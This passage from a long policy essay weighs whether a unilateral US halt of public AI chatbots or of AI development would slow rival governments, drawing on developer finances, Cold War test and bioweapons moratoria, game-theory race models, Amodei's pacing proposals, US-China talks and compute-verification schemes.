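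| Nobody covers it, and the developer protects its 20 units of remaining service | 70 | 50 |
| Business customers buy all the freed computing, and revenue holds | 100 | 60 |

**Outside investment** has mattered most so far. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's computing bill fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. For a time, then, investors paid for at least half of its computing. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 reportedly showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). If 60% to 70% of that revenue came from consumers, losing all of them would have cost OpenAI $8 billion to $9 billion, or roughly a quarter of what it spent. That is close to the break-even point in the example, although OpenAI's costs include much besides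 computing.

Anthropic has a larger cushion. At the end of June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, as quoted in TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This is about 40 times what it earned from subscriptions in the preceding six months. Its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It needs much of this money for its computing contracts, which could total $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. Still, it could lose every subscriber without having to cut research soon.

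However, a halt would also affect investment. Investors have valued these companies on the expectation of rapid growth, and they might fear that a government that closed one popular product would close another. If they pulled back, a developer could lose far more money than it lost in subscriptions. A short halt with a known end date would carry much less of this risk than a permanent ban.

Business customers would keep paying if the public app closed, which would protect the research budget. But Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has, so it could sell the chips the app had used to those customers rather than give them to its researchers. Over several years, it might also find fewer new business customers, because it offers free access partly so that people will get used to Claude and ask their employers to buy it.

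Anthropic's own figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If subscribers use computing in proportion to what they pay, they take about 5 of the company's 100 units, and free users take about 7. Closing the public service would free those 12 units and raise research from 66 to 78. If Anthropic then lost all its subscription revenue and cut its computing by the same 20%, research would fall to about 62. If investors covered the lost revenue, research would stay at 78. Subscribers on a flat fee may well use more computing per dollar than other customers, which would make the 12-unit gain larger.

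State funding is currently a small part of chatbot companies' revenue. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, while subscriptions brought in about $6.4 billion a year at the early 2026 rate. A government would have to increase its purchases more than sixtyfold to replace that subscription revenue. Federal contracts also influence other buyers. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that sum.

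The American government could still replace the revenue from those subscriptions, which would take less than 1% of the defence budget. It would probably want something in return, such as earlier access or models that suit its own work. A halt that the public saw as slowing AI would then leave the developer with at least as much computing power for research, and make the state a much more important customer.

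## Earlier unilateral limits on weapons research

Most of the AI halts of 2023 to 2026 ended within weeks, too soon to show how a rival government would have used the time. Some earlier limits on weapons research lasted for years. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the nuclear powers stopped testing again in the 1990s. The superpowers matched each other's test pauses, at least for a time, and could largely check each other's compliance. Biological weapons work was much harder to check, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after Nixon's decision.

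### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting nuclear tests. Before deciding whether to follow, President Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could cheat undetected. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

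All three countries hurried through more tests that autumn, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in November. All three then stopped testing for almost three years, although they had not signed a treaty. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

The moratorium covered explosions but not other weapons research. Designers at Los Alamos reviewed old test data and found a safety problem. A bomb's conventional explosive squeezes its plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts. In a safe design, an accident that sets off the explosive at a single point should produce no significant nuclear explosion. By June 1959, the designers doubted that four weapon systems already in service met this standard.

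Their computers were too weak to settle the question, and a full test would have broken the moratorium. So they fired devices containing very little nuclear material and added more in small steps until they detected the beginnings of a chain reaction. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) counts 35 such experiments at Los Alamos. Eisenhower approved the programme without announcing it, on the understanding that this was "not a nuclear weapon test". The largest experiment released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of explosive. That is less than one twenty-millionth of the energy of the five-kiloton blasts the Geneva experts hoped to detect underground, so Moscow could not have detected it from a distance.

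The Soviet Union also prepared for the possibility of resuming tests. It began digging test tunnels on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya in 1960, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. On 10 July 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he would resume testing that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to others. Sakharov's team then designed and built the largest bomb in history in under four months, partly by reusing a casing from a project abandoned in the 1950s, as Wellerstein describes in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021).

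The United States was also making plans. In early August 1961, President Kennedy approved laboratory experiments of up to one ton, and his national security adviser asked for a standby test plan, according to *August 1961*, a State Department list of documents from that month.

### Who gained from the first pause

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began on 1 September. It fired 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, according to the foreword to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. The United States had dismantled most of its test facilities, and many of its testing experts had moved to other work. It held an underground test on 15 September, but its first atmospheric test did not come until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. Politics caused part of that delay. Kennedy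 wanted to use Christmas Island in the Pacific, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was reluctant to allow it, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The nuclear test moratorium is the best historical support for the claim that a pause helps whichever side prepares to break it. But the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union when the moratorium began. Thorn and Westervelt write that it had already done the key tests for its later cruise missiles and multiple-warhead missiles. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, said his country resumed testing because of the American lead.

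The moratorium slowed weapons research while it lasted. Wellerstein judges that the lack of testing stifled warhead innovation, although stockpiles kept growing. The two sides then rushed through much of the delayed work, testing more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each could detect the other's tests without sending inspectors. They could not agree on how to check for underground tests. American negotiators at first wanted 20 inspections a year and later considered as few as five, while Khrushchev offered two or three and finally none. Underground testing therefore continued, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it routine.

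### Nixon's renunciation and Biopreparat

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research to defence, such as immunisation. His decision directly covered the government's own laboratories. The Army's stockpiles were gone by 1972, and the government converted weapons facilities to other uses, including cancer research. Nixon kept nuclear weapons and a chemical programme for deterrence and retaliation, which limited what he gave up.

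Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text. Governments signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972, months after the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its offensive programme.

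The new programme used a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, alongside facilities in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the Soviet program's expansion less to Nixon's restraint than to fear of falling behind in genetic engineering and ambition within Soviet science. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern biology and knew the military could provide it. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody would fund ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine.

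Nixon's decision may even have helped Soviet opponents of their country's biological weapons programme, some of whom already thought such weapons were useless. But the programme's supporters could claim that the Americans had merely moved the work to companies and universities, and the KGB told Soviet laboratory staff that the American programme continued. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons facilities in 1972, its leader complained that the tour was superficial.

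American agencies made this suspicion easier to believe. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent fed the Soviets false reports of a secret American programme until mid-1971. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to expand. The Soviet documents that could settle the matter remain secret.

An accidental release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's true size from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. He described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992.

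Even then, exposure did not quickly end the programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised access to military laboratories, but talks on access collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg could not establish whether or when the programme ended.

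The Soviet Union gained less from its head start than might be expected from its number of sites. By 1990 its stockpiles still held ordinary strains rather than genetically modified ones, and its delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the United States.

### The testing pauses of the 1990s

No other country matched Gorbachev's 1985 halt to Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration rejected the idea, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, according to Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*. Gorbachev announced another pause in October 1991, and this time the United States followed. Congress imposed a nine-month halt in 1992, and President Clinton extended it.

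Other nuclear powers took longer to stop testing. France stopped in 1992 but carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, and China continued until July 1996. That September, governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

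The American weapons laboratories replaced nuclear tests with supercomputer simulations of ageing warheads, which they check against records from more than 1,000 earlier American tests. They also run experiments in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. This work gives them confidence in existing designs, but much less in a radically new one.

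In 1959 Los Alamos had no adequate substitute for a nuclear test, so the testing moratorium left some of its weapons problems unsolved. By the 1990s it had faster computers and decades of data. The test ban gave the government a lasting reason to buy supercomputers, which helps explain why the weapons laboratories had the machines and staff to train their own language model, Chandler, in 2025.

Seismic monitoring also improved. The treaty's detection network, though incomplete, picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. Countries still disagree about very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to a strict ban, and in 2025 President Trump claimed that Russia and China were testing secretly. Both countries denied it.

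### Why the outcomes differed

| | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Biological weapons, from 1969 | Nuclear tests, from 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders detect a breach? | Yes for large explosions, often not for small underground ones | Rarely, because weapons work could pass as civilian biology | Yes, except for very small explosions |
| Did the rival match the halt? | Yes, until September 1961 | No, it secretly expanded | Yes, and the Soviet pause came first |
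| Did the halt cover the state's own laboratories? | Explosions only | All offensive work | Explosions only |

Khrushchev ended the first moratorium on nuclear testing even though other countries could detect large tests. Because they could, he was unable to resume such tests and keep the benefits secret, and Kennedy could respond within days. By contrast, breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention went unproven for 17 years after the signing.

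Ease of detection only partly explains why the 1990s testing pause lasted. The Cold War was ending, both countries had large arsenals they already trusted, and American designers had a way to maintain theirs without testing. A government under greater pressure might have resumed testing even if its rivals could easily detect it.

### How far the comparison fits AI

A public chatbot's closure is easier to detect than a bomb test, since anyone abroad can try to log in. But a rival would learn very little about military AI from it, because a laboratory can run a model on an isolated network without producing any sign that outsiders could measure. Even Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

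Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes an enormous data centre. Satellite photographs can show the buildings and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a military model, serving shoppers or forecasting the weather. Similarly, the same biological equipment can be used to make vaccines or weapons. Adapting a model with published weights takes far fewer chips and would be even harder to notice.

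A rival could also react as the Soviet military did to Nixon's decision. If the United States closed ChatGPT and Claude, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the companies had moved their chips and staff to secret government work. They would have better grounds than the KGB had, because closing the chatbots would leave American military AI legal and its laboratories open.

In each of these precedents, governments stopped something their own weapons programmes did, which is the biggest problem with using them to justify a chatbot halt. A closer AI equivalent would be a pause in training or deploying military models.

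Some scholars nevertheless find nuclear history useful for AI policy. Matthijs Maas (2019), in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that norms and organised groups of experts helped slow or redirect nuclear competition and could do the same for military AI. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks that if governments prepare early, they could reduce the problems of verifying AI limits to a level that nuclear negotiators have managed before. Both papers concern agreed limits on states' actions, which a ban on a consumer app would not provide.

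In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a technology is hardest to limit when outsiders cannot tell its military uses from its civilian ones and it is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look inside so many places that they expose unrelated secrets. AI fits this description much better than nuclear testing does, which is a reason for caution in comparing the two.

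In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to control AI the way governments control nuclear weapons, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse. Their objection is strong for openly published models like DeepSeek's but weaker for the next frontier training run, which still needs chips in quantities that few companies or governments can assemble.

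## Whether a unilateral halt slows a rival government

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks it would cost the United States its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). The argument against halting alone runs as follows:

1. Rival governments will keep developing AI whatever the United States does.
2. A lead in AI matters for national security.
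3. A halt gives up some or all of that lead.
4. The United States should therefore not halt alone.

This argument is compatible with a halt that both countries join. It also applies only to halts that slow development, so anyone who uses it against a ban on public chatbots has to show that the ban would slow research too.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead in AI matters. He asks which abilities the lead is in, how long it lasts, and how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

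Whether a unilateral halt slows a rival government depends partly on how fast a government can put a better model to use. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude on its classified systems, so a four-month lead between developers could disappear before most officers noticed it. Cyber operations are different, because an agency can use a tool like Mythos Preview as soon as it gets access.

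### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when halting is a mistake. Each cell in the tables below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. "Halt" means a halt to development.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China halts | China continues |
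|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China halts, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If China continues, the United States gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. Continuing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both countries continue and get 1 each. They would each have gotten 3 by halting together.

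Now suppose both governments fear that a race could end in a disaster that harms the winner as well. Winning alone becomes less attractive and a joint halt more so. This gives an assurance game:

| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China continues, the United States should still continue. But if China halts, the United States now does better to halt too, because halting gives it a payoff of 4 and continuing gives it 3. Let *p* be the probability that China halts. The expected payoff to the United States is 4*p* from halting and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from continuing. Halting is better when *p* is above one half.

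If China sees the United States halt first, it halts too in the assurance game, because halting gives it 4 and continuing gives it 3. In the prisoner's dilemma those two payoffs are reversed, so China continues and the United States gets 0. Both governments need the assurance game's payoffs for both to halt. If the United States has them but China still has those of the prisoner's dilemma, China continues whatever the United States does, so the United States has to continue too.

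A joint halt can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if the governments face the choice repeatedly. Suppose each halts for as long as the other does and resumes for good after a breach. A government that cheats gains one point in that round, by getting 4 instead of 3, and then loses two points in every later round. It has nothing to gain from cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this works only if the other side notices the breach.

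A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, models a race between two players. Aditya Sinha summarises it in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express. The model has four parameters: the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would pause but fear the other will not, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The model implies that the laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and that having fewer chips does not stop it.

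### How competition affects precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Several teams compete to build transformative AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins.

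The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

How the teams behave depends on what they know. If *μ* = 1, enmity is complete and everyone knows everyone's capability, the second-placed team loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, so it does. The leader can then take precautions only up to the size of its lead without falling behind. A leader that is 0.3 ahead sets *s* at 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is 1/(*n* + 1).

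If no team knows even its own capability, each has to balance a safer victory against a smaller chance of winning. In equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own choice, *s* is *μ*/(*ne*), or 1/*n* here. These formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
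| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The danger therefore rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about each other. Enmity also has a large effect. If two uninformed teams each valued the other's safe success half as much as their own, both would take full precautions. Extra teams and enmity have the most effect when risk-taking matters more than skill. When *μ* is large, so that skill matters more, the best team is often far enough ahead to be careful and still win.

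A unilateral halt removes one team from the race. Going from three teams to two lowers the risk of disaster for everyone, but a team with complete enmity toward its rivals gains nothing from quitting, because it values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster. The United States also has several teams, so if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be racing each other and China.

The model leaves out much that matters here. It has one prize and one finishing line, whereas governments keep adopting better AI systems. Teams in the model also choose their precautions only once and cannot make agreements. Its most useful lesson for this debate is that a leader can give up some of its lead to take more precautions, which raises the question of how much lead a halt would use up.

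### A development halt and a chatbot halt

Suppose the leading country is four months ahead and halts development for six months. If the rival keeps going at full speed, it ends two months ahead. If it can manage only half speed, it makes three months of progress and is still one month behind.

The general calculation is:

lead afterwards = *L* + *H* × (*c* − *r*)

*L* is the leader's lead when the halt starts and *H* is the length of the halt, both in months. During the halt, the leader develops at speed *c* and the rival at speed *r*, where 1 is normal speed. If the leader halts all development, *c* is 0, but it may stay at 1 if the leader closes only its public chatbot.

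| What the leader does for six months | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts all development | 0 | 1 | −2 months |
| Halts all development | 0 | 0.5 | 1 month |
| Closes the chatbot and continues all internal work | 1 | 1 | 4 months |
| Closes the chatbot and loses some computing power | 0.93 | 1 | 3.6 months |

The last row uses the earlier example of a developer whose research fell from 60 units of computing power to 56 after it lost its subscribers. If progress falls in proportion to computing power, as assumed here, internal work would have to drop to a third of its normal speed for a six-month closure to erase the four-month lead.

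A rival that catches up may also slow down. Following is usually easier than leading, because the follower already knows that a method works. So even if China would catch up, the two-month Chinese lead in the first row is probably too large.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, a small example of a unilateral halt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks would be almost a quarter of a six-month lead. But one company's delay need not shrink the country's lead, because other American developers can keep releasing models, as Google did with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An American agency that wanted a newer model could buy Google's.

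### Objections to the race argument

The calculation above depends heavily on the rival's speed. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that regulating American AI would not hand the lead to China, because Chinese developers of language models were well behind and relied heavily on research published abroad. If half of a rival's progress comes from following the leader, a halt by the leader could eventually cut the rival's speed in half.

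That objection has weakened since 2023. According to a Fortune report that Kumari cites, Chinese developers have found their own ways to get more from limited computing power. Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at around a fifth of the American cost, according to the same report, although American models remain better at the hardest work. Papers and weights that are already public would remain available during a halt, and a follower may not run out of things to copy in six months.

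Chinese developers can also train their own models on American models' answers, which is called distillation. Closing ChatGPT, Claude and their APIs worldwide would stop this, but a development halt that left them open would not. The closure could therefore hurt a rival that relied mainly on distillation more than the halt would.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether there is a race of the kind American officials describe. He argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is pushing to reach superhuman AI first, and that talk of a race helps those who want less regulation. Such talk can also create the race it describes, because each government prepares for what it thinks the other is doing.

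But a government can be a military rival without trying to build superhuman AI. The PLA's purchases show steady demand for AI tools, and nothing suggests that it would stop buying them because the United States had halted consumer chatbots. A race that began as rhetoric can also become real once both sides spend money on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against the claim that Beijing would never accept limits on the most dangerous research than against the prediction that the PLA will keep adopting AI.

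Another objection is that a state may be unable to exploit a lead in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project, first by espionage and cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. Each state might then hold back because it expected sabotage. A country that halted could still threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate, so it would have less to fear from one.

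This sort of deterrence requires a government to detect a dangerous project in time, judge correctly how advanced it is and damage it without starting a war. Nuclear deterrence has clearer signals, since a missile launch is much easier to recognize than a dangerous training run. Sabotage would also do little against a military that adapts published weights on a modest number of chips. And if a country had fallen behind in hacking tools, its threats might be less credible, which is a reason not to halt work on those tools unilaterally.

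### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's essays

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. The letter did not ask OpenAI to close ChatGPT, and the leading developers did not adopt the pause.

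Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous AI. By 2026, he argues, researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

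In July 2026, AI company employees, including many at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for verifiable coordination between companies and governments. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors. The essay explicitly does not call for a halt to training.

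Amodei accepts much of the argument against halting alone. According to Kumari, he thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because a Chinese lead would be a serious national security risk. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants better protection against the theft and distillation of models. He expects such measures to widen the American lead over three to five years.

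Sinha objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. Both are possible in the lead calculation, because export controls would slow the rival. If they cut its speed to two thirds, a country with a four-month lead could halt for six months and end level. But the controls may also convince China's leaders that pacing is a trick, which would make a joint limit harder to reach.

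There are signs of that reaction. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, said the American companies' proposal was a response to Chinese competition, meant "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The China Daily article also said the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, so it did not reject every limit.

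In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines American legislation instead. The legislation would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Anthropic has begun a small experiment of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

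Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer delay would be enough to matter for safety, but if only the United States observed the waits, it would also use up the whole lead that Amodei thinks American developers have. The real delay would be shorter, because human researchers and older models could keep working during each wait.

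### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping created a formal dialogue on AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House, which called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council, which called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements otherwise largely match. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

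On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings while the two countries continued to compete.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, except for companies with American headquarters, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

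Trump and Xi reached their most relevant agreement for state AI work at that meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

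Unlike a chatbot halt, this agreement covers what armed forces do. But it restricts only one use of AI, so governments can still develop, train and buy as much of it as they like. Its wording is also so loose that an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day on a model's advice would count as "involved" in every decision.

Accounts of the summit's wider results differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on safety guardrails but doesn't say what they are. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*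 (2026).

By early December the two governments had a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and a statement about human control. They had not announced any limit on training, computing power or the speed of development, so neither could yet count on the other to match a halt.

### What checking a mutual limit would require

Amodei thinks an agreement with China would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that cheating would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage. Kumari describes a range of possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few dangerous uses of AI. More ambitious ones would add tests for acute risks, a global standards body and limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A limit on AI development as a whole would be the hardest to keep, because the reward for cheating would be so large.

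Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped but can't measure how fast AI is improving itself. Negotiators would need to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the computation used in a single training run.

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check such a limit:

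1. Governments track the supply of advanced chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large training run.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on.
3. Developers keep enough information about each training run to show how they produced those weights.
4. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the records match a declared, permitted run.

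Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips were used in a forbidden run and inspectors picked *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips were used in the run and inspectors checked 300, that chance would be about 95%. This method is weak if the chip register is incomplete, because a sample drawn from declared chips cannot reveal a hidden data centre, and China already makes some of its own chips.

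Detecting cheating quickly matters as much as detecting it with certainty. If one side halts fully while the other cheats at normal speed, the honest side loses a month of its lead for every month the cheating goes undiscovered. A country four months ahead could tolerate three months of undetected cheating, but a country with no lead could tolerate almost none. The country that is behind would therefore want faster and more intrusive inspections than the leader, and the leader would have more secrets to protect from inspectors.

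The race model gives another reason to limit what inspectors learn, because teams in that model take fewer precautions when they know one another's capabilities. Inspectors should ideally report only whether a country has stayed within the limit, not how good its models are. This would be difficult, because the people who examine weights and training records are likely to learn a lot about both.

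Amodei's outside evaluators could supply some of the evidence for American companies, but Sinha questions their independence. A bank supervisor employs its own examiners, whereas an AI developer invites and contracts its evaluators and has a narrow power to redact what they publish. China would have little reason to trust reports written under those conditions. These evaluators also work inside companies, so they would not see a model that Los Alamos trains on a classified machine or one that a PLA institute adapts on an isolated network. A mutual limit on state AI work would need inspectors in such places, and neither government has offered to admit them.
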